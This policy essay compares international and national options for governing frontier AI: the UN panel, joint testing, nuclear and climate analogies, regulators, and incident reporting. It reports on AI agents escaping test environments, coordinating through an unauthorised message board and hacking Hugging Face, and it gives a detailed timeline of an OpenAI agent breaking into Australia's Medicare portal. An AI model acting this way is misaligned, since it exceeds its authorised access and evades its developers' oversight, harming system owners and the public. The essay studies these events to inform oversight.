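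The older of the two scientific efforts is the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at the Bletchley summit in 2023. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, more than 100 experts contribute, and an advisory panel of nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations comments on the drafts. The second edition came out in February 2026 without the backing of the United States. It reviews the evidence on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI and on how well safeguards work, and it leaves policy to governments. No treaty or UN resolution supports the report, and Britain's AI Security Institute provides its secretariat, so the report depends heavily on the British government's willingness to continue.

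The UN panel has a firmer legal basis, since the General Assembly created it by consensus in August 2025. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries answered an open call for members. The secretary-general picked 40 of them for expertise and for a balance of regions, disciplines and sexes, with no more than two from any country. Members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. UN officials run the secretariat but have no right to review or approve the findings, so the panel has more freedom over its reports than Canada's advisory group does.

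The appointments drew more opposition than the resolution. The United States requested a recorded vote in February 2026 and called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. It lost by 117 votes to 2, and only Paraguay voted with it. Ukraine abstained because it suspected that the Russian member had close ties to state institutions, including a state-owned bank. The panel still includes two Americans and two Chinese scientists, whose terms end in February 2029.

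The panel first met on March 3, elected Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs, and published its preliminary report on July 1. Four months is fast for 40 people from every region. The report describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers need evidence before they act but may have missed their chance by the time it is clear. It also says that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. The panel will publish its first comprehensive report in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026).

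It can also publish shorter briefs between reports. In September it described how a group of OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environments in July, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A government without its own AI institute could read this independent account about two months after the event.

The panel's mandate limits it to synthesising existing research on non-military AI. It can't demand a company's records or run its own tests on an unreleased model, so its reports depend on what companies, institutes and academics have already found and shared.

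The two scientific reports broadly agree. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a July meeting whose participants noticed that both reports cover disruption to jobs, biosecurity and threats to individual autonomy, and that both identify gaps in how developers measure and reduce risks before release. The agreement is useful to a minister who wants to know what is uncontroversial, but it is weaker as independent confirmation, because Bengio leads one report and co-leads the other, and both draw on much the same published research.

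### Shared testing

Institutes from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States have worked together since November 2024, at first as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation* reports that after a meeting in San Diego they became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as coordinator. The new name omits "safety", which the British and American institutes had already dropped from their own names.

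The network has run three joint exercises, mainly to find out whether institutes that test the same model get comparable results. In the first, members documented their methods in detail and ran a model on two testing platforms, according to NIST. The second measured how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

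The third and largest exercise tested agents, which are models that plan a task and use software tools to carry it out. In the part that Singapore led, participants checked whether two models would leak sensitive information or assist with fraud. They used about 1,500 tasks in nine languages, including Kiswahili, Farsi and Telugu. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that, in its best language, one model handled about 57% of tasks safely and the other about 35%. In an earlier exercise on ordinary conversation, the best results were around 99%. The models and topics were different, so the comparison is only suggestive, but a drop that large makes it risky to assume that a model that is safe in conversation will also be safe as an agent.

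Participants also tried using other models to grade the agents' behaviour. These automatic judges disagreed with human graders in about 23% and 28% of cases, and in most languages they were too lenient. This is a problem for anyone planning a global testing body, because human graders who speak Telugu and understand fraud are hard to find, and automatic grading was the obvious substitute.

Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the cybersecurity part on two open models. When they doubled the limit on how much text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, the agents completed almost no additional tasks. The participants warned that this might not hold for more capable models, and the limit did matter for the newer models that the British institute later ran on The Last Ones. The agents also ran into software bugs in 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, so the testers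 may have caused some of the failures.

Shared testing needs these results because two institutes that used different token limits could honestly publish contradictory findings about the same model. In 2026 members met in Seoul and completed their first guide to good practice, which covers choosing benchmarks, getting a model to perform at its best and keeping adequate records.

The United States is a member of the network, but the published lists of participants in the second and third exercises don't include it. However, the new guide builds on a NIST document, as UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) acknowledges, so American methods are spreading through the network even when American testers don't take part.

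Access to models before release still depends on agreements between developers and individual governments, chiefly the American and British ones, so membership in the network doesn't give Kenya's institute a right to examine OpenAI's next model. A joint evaluation of an unreleased frontier model, with the results available to all ten members, would go much further than anything the network has described.

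### Political agreement

The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance is the most inclusive of the existing forums and the least powerful. It can't make or enforce rules. The General Assembly created it in the same resolution as the scientific panel, which presents its reports at the Dialogue. The first session, in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026, drew more than 3,000 people, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The session ended with a summary by the two co-chairs.

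Tanner and colleagues report that in the consultations beforehand, which produced over 1,500 written submissions, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. A ministry with no AI researchers would probably want a data centre and some trained staff before it takes a position on loss of control. An international safety body will therefore have trouble attracting poorer countries unless it also offers them something they can use.

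The next session is on May 3 and 4, 2027, in New York, according to EconoTimes' *South Korean Envoy Named Co-Chair of 2027 U.N. AI Governance Dialogue* (2026). The General Assembly has not yet authorised any later sessions.

A group of leaders went further in September 2026 with *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which is on the Finnish president's website. The first version, on September 21, was signed by leaders or ministers of Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates, and by the president of the European Commission. By the next day, 21 countries had signed. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier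 AI control call*, 2026).

The leaders asked companies to adopt safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and to give qualified outside evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

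The statement is more cautious than the headlines about it. The word "mandatory" appears in a request to companies, and the statement does not specify which government would make testing compulsory or what would happen to a model that failed. An institution that can "enable" verification might have inspectors, or it might only publish methods for others to use. Still, 21 governments have now endorsed the idea of compulsory testing, and some of them can act on it without waiting for the UN. Australia announced its regulator seven weeks later.

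Britain, France and Japan were among nine governments that signed a related declaration in Paris on November 9, along with nine companies (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). The companies included Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral AI, but not Google or Meta. The signatories agreed to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format in a shared public repository. Developers committed to having ways to shut down models under their control, including during training. They made a looser promise to support outside testing only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".

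*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a complaint from CeSIA, a French AI safety group, that the declaration lacks enforcement power. CeSIA is right that the text is weak, since it contains no deadlines or penalties, but the repository could still be valuable. An official in Sierra Leone, which signed the declaration, could look up how a model did on the same test in three countries without asking anyone for access.

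The next opportunity for a binding agreement is Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in September that he wanted to use the presidency to broker a global agreement on AI, and in November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opened its call for evidence on a convention. The G20 is a sensible forum because the United States, China and India are all members. But a year is very little time to negotiate a treaty, and neither Burnham nor the committee has a draft that those three countries have accepted.

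### The nuclear comparison

People who want an institution with inspectors often point to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons must declare all their nuclear material and let the agency check it. Inspectors measure the material, seal containers, review camera footage and take swabs that can reveal undeclared work. They mainly look for the disappearance of a "significant quantity", roughly the amount needed for a first bomb, which the agency puts at 8 kilograms for plutonium.

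The agency can't order a country to close a plant. If its board of 35 member states finds that a country has broken its obligations, it can report the country to the UN Security Council, as it did with Iran in 2006. The Council may then impose sanctions, unless a permanent member vetoes them. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb four years later. Even so, the agency gives hostile governments a set of facts they can argue from, and nothing comparable exists for AI.

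The founding bargain of the International Atomic Energy Agency would also suit many countries. A state that accepts inspections gets help with nuclear power, medicine and agriculture. An AI agency could similarly offer states computing power, training and access to good models if they accept common safety rules. This would meet the demand for capacity-building that governments expressed in Geneva.

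The comparison with nuclear inspection is weak because inspectors could not detect the theft of a model by taking inventory. Plutonium is scarce, takes large plants to produce, and is missing from one place if somebody moves it to another. A model is a file, so a thief can copy it perfectly and leave the original where the inspector last saw it.

Inspectors could count chips instead. Training a frontier model takes a very large number of specialised chips in buildings that use as much electricity as a town, so it is hard to hide. About 90% of the computing power of the 500 largest AI supercomputers is in two countries, so a chip inspectorate could start with a fairly short list of sites. But the same chips can train a dangerous model or predict the weather, and inspectors can't tell which by counting them. Running a finished model also takes much less computing than training it. A chip inspectorate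 might therefore catch a secret training run, but it would be nearly useless against copies of a model that is already public.

A political difference may be the bigger obstacle. The IAEA mostly inspects countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. The five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises accept only the inspections they volunteer for. An AI agency with the same arrangement would have full access to countries such as Norway but very little to the United States or China, where the most advanced models are developed.

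### The climate comparison

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988, relies on volunteer scientists to review the published research on climate change. Representatives of its 195 member governments then approve the summary line by line. The IPCC doesn't carry out inspections and can't set emission limits. Its influence comes from the approval, because a government that has accepted a sentence about warming can't easily dispute it at the next negotiation.

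Like the IPCC, the UN panel on AI reviews existing research and does not prescribe policy, but it settles its text without governments present. This protects the scientists from diplomats who want an awkward finding removed. It also means that no government has committed itself to the panel's conclusions, so the American delegation, which opposed the panel's existence, will find them easy to ignore.

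The other large difference is speed. An IPCC assessment takes six or seven years, while the AI panel has to report annually, as CFR's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* explains. The longer cycle allows much more extensive review of drafts, and the AI panel's briefs get even less scrutiny than its annual reports. The speed is probably worth the lost review. A seven-year assessment begun in 2020, when GPT-3 was new and could barely hold a conversation, would not be out until 2027.

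Climate scientists also have better access to evidence than the AI panel does. Thousands of weather stations, ships and satellites measure the atmosphere, and oil companies can't stop anyone from taking these measurements. Much of the most important evidence about frontier models is in the developers' own logs and test results. Without access to those, a scientific panel may describe researchers' disagreements very well but be unable to resolve them.

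### Refusal, delay and secrecy

Neither America nor China, the countries that matter most, has agreed to supervision by an international body. At the UN Security Council's first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, on September 23, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The American government prefers coalitions that it leads, such as Pax Silica, an initiative on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths that has 24 signatories. China is more enthusiastic about international institutions, including one of its own. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, which may have its headquarters there. The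 world could easily end up with two sets of AI institutions that don't recognise each other's tests.

Supporters can point out that refusal has not been total, since American officials still belong to the testing network. The Center on International Cooperation describes a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents, which suggests that the two will cooperate where both fear the same accident. The United States and the Soviet Union helped found the IAEA during the Cold War for a similar reason. But an AI deal would have to restrict its two most important members, the United States and China, while the nuclear deal mostly restricted other countries.

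Countries without frontier developers could also begin on their own. They can test open-weight models together without asking permission, and they can agree to admit closed models to their markets only after a common test. The signatories of the September call include Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain and the president of the Commission. A developer would find it much harder to abandon all of those markets than just one.

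Delay is a serious problem for treaties and a smaller one for technical work. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force 13 years after the IAEA was founded. UN members agreed in September 2024 to create a scientific panel on AI and appointed its members 17 months later, but once the panel existed, it published within months. This favours setting up the scientific and testing bodies first, with a mandate broad enough that they needn't return to the General Assembly whenever the technology changes. These bodies wouldn't help with a decision to stop a model, which somebody has to make within days, and the Dialogue meets for only two days a year.

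Secrecy is a harder problem, because each additional government that sees the details of a dangerous capability makes it more likely that one of them will leak or use them. No American agency would send the NSA's classified benchmark to a body with 193 members, and Ukraine's objection to a single Russian scientist suggests how such a proposal would fare. Canada's AI safety institute recommends "selective disclosure", in which evaluators would explain the purpose and method of a test but withhold the data on weapons and hacking and the techniques that got past a model's safeguards.

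Relying on one institute's results would work well for most tests, such as those for fraud or for safety in different languages, because other institutes could repeat the work and catch mistakes. For biological weapons, the details would be confidential, so most members couldn't check the verdict. The IAEA also keeps much of its inspection data confidential, but its inspectors come from many countries and work for the agency. An AI agency could likewise hire and clear its own testers, provided that the American and Chinese governments let them in.

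## The case for relying on existing regulators

An AI agency with its own cleared testers would take years to set up, and some people doubt that governments need one. They would leave AI to the authorities that already supervise banks, hospitals, advertising and personal data. A model can't harm a patient until somebody uses it in the patient's care, a setting that health regulators know well. They can recognise a dangerous dosing error and already have the legal power to stop it.

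The best-known scholarly version of this view is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed nearly everything but took decades to do so. They argue against controlling AI mainly at the model, because the model lacks the context needed to identify misuse. A request for a persuasive email can look the same whether the sender wants to sell shoes or steal passwords. The fraud is much easier to detect at a mail server, when 10,000 copies go out with a link to a fake bank. They would therefore put most defences against misuse downstream of the model. They oppose licensing developers, partly because it would concentrate the technology in a few firms.

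Relying on downstream defences works well for email fraud but less well for pathogens, where a failure of those defences could be catastrophic. GPT-6.2 Astra's success on the Zero Energy range is also a problem for the argument, because a model that breaks into a network unaided might never operate in a regulated setting. Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably answer that organisations should harden their networks.

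In November 2025 the two published a list of shared positions with the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes people within a few years. Both groups wanted developers to be more transparent and governments to be able to track what the industry is doing. They also agreed that AI would stop being a normal technology if companies soon deployed systems that could do nearly everything people can. So even the leading scholarly critics of licensing want the government to monitor the most advanced models, which a testing institute could do without any power to block them.

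### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, opposes Amodei's plan for compulsory testing and blocking powers. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that he called the plan "regulatory capture" and argued that it would impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb". He also thought it could not work for the many small custom models that businesses are adopting.

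If compliance cost $20 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue could easily pay it, but a start-up with $10 million in revenue would have to close. This objection applies only if the start-up has to comply, so its strength depends heavily on which models the law covers.

Sacks made that point better in October, about a bill he said Anthropic had written. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that the bill treated models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier models, the same figure the EU uses to presume systemic risk. Sacks thought some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies" but expected it to cover most of Silicon Valley eventually. He is right that a fixed threshold covers more firms as computing gets cheaper. South Korea's rule avoids much of this problem because a model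 must exceed 10^26 operations and also meet separate tests for being state of the art and for the severity of its risks, as Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*.

Sacks would rather rely on product liability and market pressure. In September he told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they wanted to, but to stop seeking an antitrust exemption or an approval process that would supersede liability (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Amodei's November outline partly answers this objection, since compliance would not protect a company from lawsuits. The EU is also strengthening liability. From December 9, 2026, its rules treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, so a person injured by a defect doesn't have to prove that the maker was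 careless.

Liability needs no new agency, and it gives a company a reason to prevent harms that no regulator has thought of. But the injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, which is hard when the product is a long conversation. Liability is also a poor deterrent to a catastrophe that would cost more than the company is worth.

Critics make a similar accusation against Sacks. Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) describes him as a venture capitalist with extensive AI investments who has steered policy to the industry's benefit. Both men have a financial interest in the outcome, so those interests do little to show who is right. Sacks is also an imperfect ally for defenders of existing regulators. He told CBS News that fears about AI were "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*),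 and he would leave more to developers than most of those defenders would.

An agency that supervises thousands of companies in many industries depends less on any one of them than a frontier AI regulator would on each of the few developers it oversees. Older agencies can still be captured, as the Federal Aviation Administration's reliance on Boeing showed.

### What existing authorities have done about chatbots

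The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, can order a company to answer questions for a study even if it does not suspect the company of an offence. On September 11, 2025, it sent such orders to seven companies whose chatbots can act as companions: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It asked how they tested for harm to children, how they made money from users' attention and what they did with the contents of conversations. The orders came nearly eleven months after a Florida mother sued Character Technologies over the death of her 14-year-old son.

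Orders of this kind give the FTC information but don't require a company to change its product. The FTC's earlier study of cloud companies' investments in AI developers took about a year to go from orders to a staff report (FTC, 2025). It is unclear whether the chatbot study has led to a report.

The FTC then opened a potentially more consequential investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies, which it confirmed on September 30, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), which summarises CBS and ABC reports, says the inquiry began in the summer and concerns unfair or deceptive practices. The FTC could issue formal demands for information and planned to question METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. ABC noted that FTC investigations can end in civil penalties, though the agency can usually impose these only on a company that has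 broken an existing order or rule.

An existing regulator also brings its government's priorities to AI oversight. In July the FTC asked for comments on a proposed policy statement about alleged political bias in chatbots, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026). Staff who work on that statement have less time for teenagers' safety.

In February 2023, before any AI safety institute existed, Italy's data protection authority ordered the maker of Replika, a companion chatbot, to stop processing Italians' data because of the risks to children and emotionally fragile people. The next month it used the same emergency power against ChatGPT. OpenAI blocked Italian users, added an age check and a way to object to the use of personal data in training, and restored the service after about four weeks.

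The Italian authority took 26 months from its first order to fine Replika's maker. The €5 million penalty, issued in April 2025, was partly for inadequate age verification (Mills, 2026, *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*). The authority could get a company to change its product within weeks because it could cut the product off. But its powers concern personal data, so it could insist on a lawful basis for using the data and on proper age checks. It would have had more trouble ordering a company to make a chatbot less likely to encourage emotional dependence.

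Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, has powers that fit the problem better. In October 2025 it required four makers of companion chatbots, including Character Technologies, to explain how they protected children, with penalties of up to A$825,000 a day for failing to answer. It had also registered industry codes that require such services to keep sexual and self-harm content away from minors. The codes took effect in March 2026, about 20 months after the commissioner asked the industry to draft them. This is the broadest outcome of the four cases, because the codes apply to companies the commissioner has never investigated.

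Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the attorneys general of eight more states sued on October 14. Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports that they accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI points to its protections for younger users. Attorneys general have long experience of proving that companies misled their customers, and they don't need a theory of AI to do it. However, the cases are only months old, and litigation like this often takes years.

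These actions are good evidence that existing authorities can deal with consumer chatbots without waiting for an AI law. They are much weaker evidence about dangerous capabilities, because none of the four authorities tested an unreleased model. Some supporters of targeted rules also dislike the remedies. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), a paper for a Washington technology think tank, lists age verification among the ineffective measures that chatbot bills have copied from social media rules. The paper also warns that nearly 100 state bills could produce a patchwork of laws, which is a risk whenever many authorities act separately.

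### Twenty jurisdictions

The August 2026 study by Schwab and colleagues is the broadest evidence on how far governments already rely on older institutions. It covers 19 countries and territories, among them Britain, Japan, Brazil and Kenya, as well as the European Union. It leaves out the United States and China because the researchers wanted to study places that have to govern models built elsewhere.

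Five researchers searched laws, official guidance, strategies and bills published by July 30, 2026 for provisions on systemic risk assessment, model evaluation, prohibitions and their monitoring, and the reporting of serious incidents. They counted an area as empty only after completing a fixed search. A language model proposed most of the entries, a researcher checked each one against the original text, and outside experts reviewed the findings for every jurisdiction. They found 382 provisions in 101 documents.

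The documents in the study named 144 bodies with a part in governing AI. About four in five existed before they took on AI work, and most of these were ministries and sectoral regulators. The study counted only nine bodies as dedicated AI regulators, and five of those, including Britain's AI Security Institute, have no enforcement powers. Of the 31 bodies that governments had created specifically for AI, only four had enforcement powers, and one of those four exists only in a Kenyan bill. Nearly half of all 144 bodies had enforcement powers, which supports the claim that older institutions hold most of the legal power.

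In finance, existing regulators can issue guidance on AI without waiting for a legislature. The study found five documents on AI from financial authorities and advisers. None was a statute, but 15 of their 21 provisions came from a body that could enforce them. A bank that ignores its supervisor's guidance can expect questions at the next inspection, and in the United Arab Emirates it may risk its licence.

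The study also found that such rules cover only what the older regime covers. A duty to report fraud applies only when there is fraud, so a serious AI failure may not have to be reported if it involves no data breach, service outage or suspicious transaction. Only four of the 97 sectoral provisions provided for an evaluation of the underlying model, and none of those four was enforceable. Some uses also don't fit clearly into any sector. According to *Science & Tech Spotlight* from GAO, Congress's audit office, nearly a fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 asked a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025, and most general chatbots are not approved medical products.

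No body in the sample had the job of combining incident reports across companies and sectors, so several regulators might each see a few failures of the same model and miss the pattern. This is probably the best argument in the study for a central body, although that body would need the reports more than the power to punish.

Eleven jurisdictions had an institute, counting the EU's AI Office, but no document named any of these institutes as responsible for monitoring breaches of prohibitions. More than half of the 127 prohibitions didn't specify how anyone would detect a breach. Where a document did name an independent monitor, it was always an older kind of body, such as a court, a police force or a certification body. Supporters of existing regulators can take this as a sign that institutes are the wrong place for enforcement, but a government could also give an institute the job of monitoring.

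The study records what the documents require, not whether anyone complies, so it can't show which arrangement works better. Governments may use older bodies because they are cheap and already there. The method probably also understates what those bodies can do, since it leaves out most general laws that don't mention this kind of AI. Italy's orders against Replika and ChatGPT relied on ordinary privacy law, so the study would not have counted them even if Italy had been in the sample. The jurisdictions in the sample have no frontier developer to supervise, so their choices are a poor guide to what the United States should do.

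### Policing and the need for new expertise

Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, argue that knowing the setting where AI is used is not enough. British police have years of experience with narrow AI, such as software that decides whether two faces match. Testers can measure how often this software is wrong and whether it makes more errors for some ethnic groups. When a general-purpose model summarises witness statements, there is no single correct summary to compare its output with, and an omission can mislead a reader even if every sentence is true.

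The usual safeguard is to have an officer check the result, but the officer can find a missing detail only by reading the statements, which takes up the time the model was supposed to save. The model's explanation of its reasoning doesn't help much, because it may have little to do with how the model reached its answer. Relins and Birks also think expert evaluation fails for now, because experts have no settled methods for judging such a system.

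They recommend pausing operational use and creating an independent body to regulate general-purpose AI in policing. It would develop tests, publish its methods and decide which uses police could adopt. It would also reassess a system when the underlying model changed, and could suspend the system's approval. They argue that the expertise is too scarce for each police force and supplier to build its own.

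The paper argues for this but reports no new data, and it overstates the difficulty in places. A police force could have officers compare 500 summaries with the original statements and count the omissions that would have changed a decision. That would give a useful error rate for one task and one version of the model, and the paper describes such evaluation as feasible. But England and Wales have 43 territorial police forces, and having each repeat the exercise after every update would be wasteful, which is a good reason to pool the work.

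The paper does not make a good case for putting all AI under one regulator. It proposes a central body only for policing, and its claim that findings transfer poorly between settings suggests that hospitals and schools would need their own tests. It does more to undermine the assumption that existing regulators have enough staff. If health, education and policing each set up such a body, they would compete for the same few evaluators. A shared institute that lent its testers to all three would need far fewer of them.

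## Do companies tell governments enough without being forced to?

Any supervisor of AI, new or existing, learns about many failures only if the developer reports them. A hospital can see that its records system went down, but the logs showing that an AI agent caused the outage may be on a server in California.

People who favour voluntary agreements apply the same reasoning to incidents as to testing. They expect a company to share an early suspicion more readily with officials who can't fine it. American aviation gives this some support. Since 1976 pilots have reported their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names, and the aviation regulator normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. But airlines must report crashes immediately.

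Supporters of compulsion reply that trust works only while disclosure carries little risk for the company. That is the case when a tester is helping to fix a safeguard, but a developer that tells a foreign government that its agent broke into a public computer system risks lawsuits, prosecution and bad publicity. Companies therefore have the most reason to delay reporting the incidents that governments most need to hear about.

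### The Medicare portal

The break-in that led Australia to plan a regulator is the best-documented test of these arguments. It counts as a test because Australia had no reporting duty specific to AI incidents at the time. On November 23, 2026, the minister for government services released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the break-in. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) takes most of the dates below from them. The dates are in Australian eastern time.

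- June 19, around 4 to 5 a.m. (still June 18 in the United States): An internal OpenAI agent is researching medical spending without the safeguards typical of public models. It fails to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then breaks into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service and retrieves public and non-public data.
- July 21: OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face break-in, according to Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*.
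- August 12: By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the Medicare incident, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".
- September 10, 2:42 a.m.: OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for cybersecurity tips from the public.
- September 11, 2:12 p.m.: Staff find the email in a daily sweep of the inbox.
- September 15: They confirm that the vulnerability exists.
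- September 19: Nine days after the email, the news has reached the prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute.
- September 24: Prime Minister Albanese tells the public, and his department begins a review.
- November 10: The government accepts the review's 18 recommendations.

The damage seems to have been small. OpenAI wrote in its email that the model had read parts of the server's program files and settings and created a small test file, but that there was no evidence it had accessed patient records. Albanese also said that no personal information was believed to have been accessed, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

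OpenAI apologised on September 28. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the company acknowledged that its models had accessed government websites without authorisation and that it should have handled its response better. At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on October 6, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said OpenAI had waited because it "wanted to understand more of the facts" first, and had since learned that it was better to notify people with partial information. By then the company had confirmed that its agents had accessed data within at least five federal and state government websites, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

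Kwon's explanation is believable, but it shows a problem with voluntary reporting. A company that wants to understand an incident before disclosing it can always find something else to investigate. OpenAI could have written on August 12 that one of its models had entered the portal and that it didn't yet know how much the model had read, which would have been enough for Services Australia to start looking.

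The case also supports the other side. OpenAI reported the break-in though it had no duty to, and at the hearing Kwon agreed that it might never have come to light without the company's email. A company determined to hide the incident could probably have done so.

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) led the government's review. The review's *Terms of Reference* asked for recommendations on reporting obligations, thresholds and pathways, and on whether existing penalties were enough to deter such incidents. PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate but called its later engagement constructive. It recommended that the government consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting".

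But they also want closer cooperation with AI companies. They recommended exploring staff exchanges and encouraging the companies to do research in Australia, partly because a local presence would give the government more leverage. They also criticised the government's own procedures. The procedures were well designed for malicious attacks, but officials were unsure whether the incident was something new, so they didn't consider its wider implications early enough.

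### What a deadline would have changed

OpenAI sent its email 83 days after the break-in. It had known about the incident for at least 29 of those days and may have been unaware of it for the other 54.

A reporting deadline would have shortened the 29-day delay. Australia's Cyber Security Act 2024 offers a possible model, since it requires businesses to report a ransomware payment within 72 hours, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Bills Digest No. 28, 2024-25*. If the same limit had applied from August 12, OpenAI would have had to notify the government by August 15, 26 days before it did. Services Australia was fixing the system within days of reading the email, so it could probably have fixed the flaw in August. Until it did, anyone else who found the flaw could have used it.

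A law could also have specified who should receive the email. It went unread for almost 36 hours because OpenAI had sent it to a public tip line, and the people responsible for national policy heard about it more than a week later. A single reporting address with somebody on duty would have prevented the first delay, but the second was mostly the government's fault.

A reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident would not have shortened the first 54 days, and a badly written one could lengthen them. OpenAI found the break-in because it searched its past records. By early October it was spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data with some 7,000 dedicated GPUs, the chips that run AI models. It had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents in which its agents did things their users hadn't intended. If companies are punished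 for what they find but nobody checks whether they looked, a rival can avoid punishment by searching less. A law that requires companies to report incidents therefore also needs to require them to keep logs and search them.

As well as imposing a duty, the 2024 Act limits what officials may do with information that a company gives the national cyber security coordinator after an incident, so that businesses are more willing to share it. An AI law could likewise combine penalties for late reports with some protection for what a prompt report contains.

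OpenAI and Anthropic said at the October hearing that they would welcome compulsory reporting. This is decent evidence against the claim that a duty to report would end cooperation, although neither company had seen a draft that included penalties.

### Who must report what

Two of the five arrangements below are in force, and a third will be within weeks. The EU's AI Act requires a report "without undue delay", and the EU's code of practice specifies how many days that means. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act use similar definitions of an incident.

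| Arrangement | Status on December 5, 2026 | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | In force; the Commission has had enforcement powers since August 2, 2026 | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights | Under the code: 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
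| California, SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent risks, an appropriate authority such as the police | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers |
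| New York, RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025; takes effect January 1, 2027 | Close to California's | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| Australia's proposal | Not yet law; legislation planned for 2027 | Cybersecurity incidents and "misaligned behaviour" | "Rapid"; no number of days yet | The federal government | "Significant"; no amount yet |
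| US task force's demand | A warning to companies, with no statute behind it | Breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get past a model's safeguards) and other problems | None published | The federal government | None specified |

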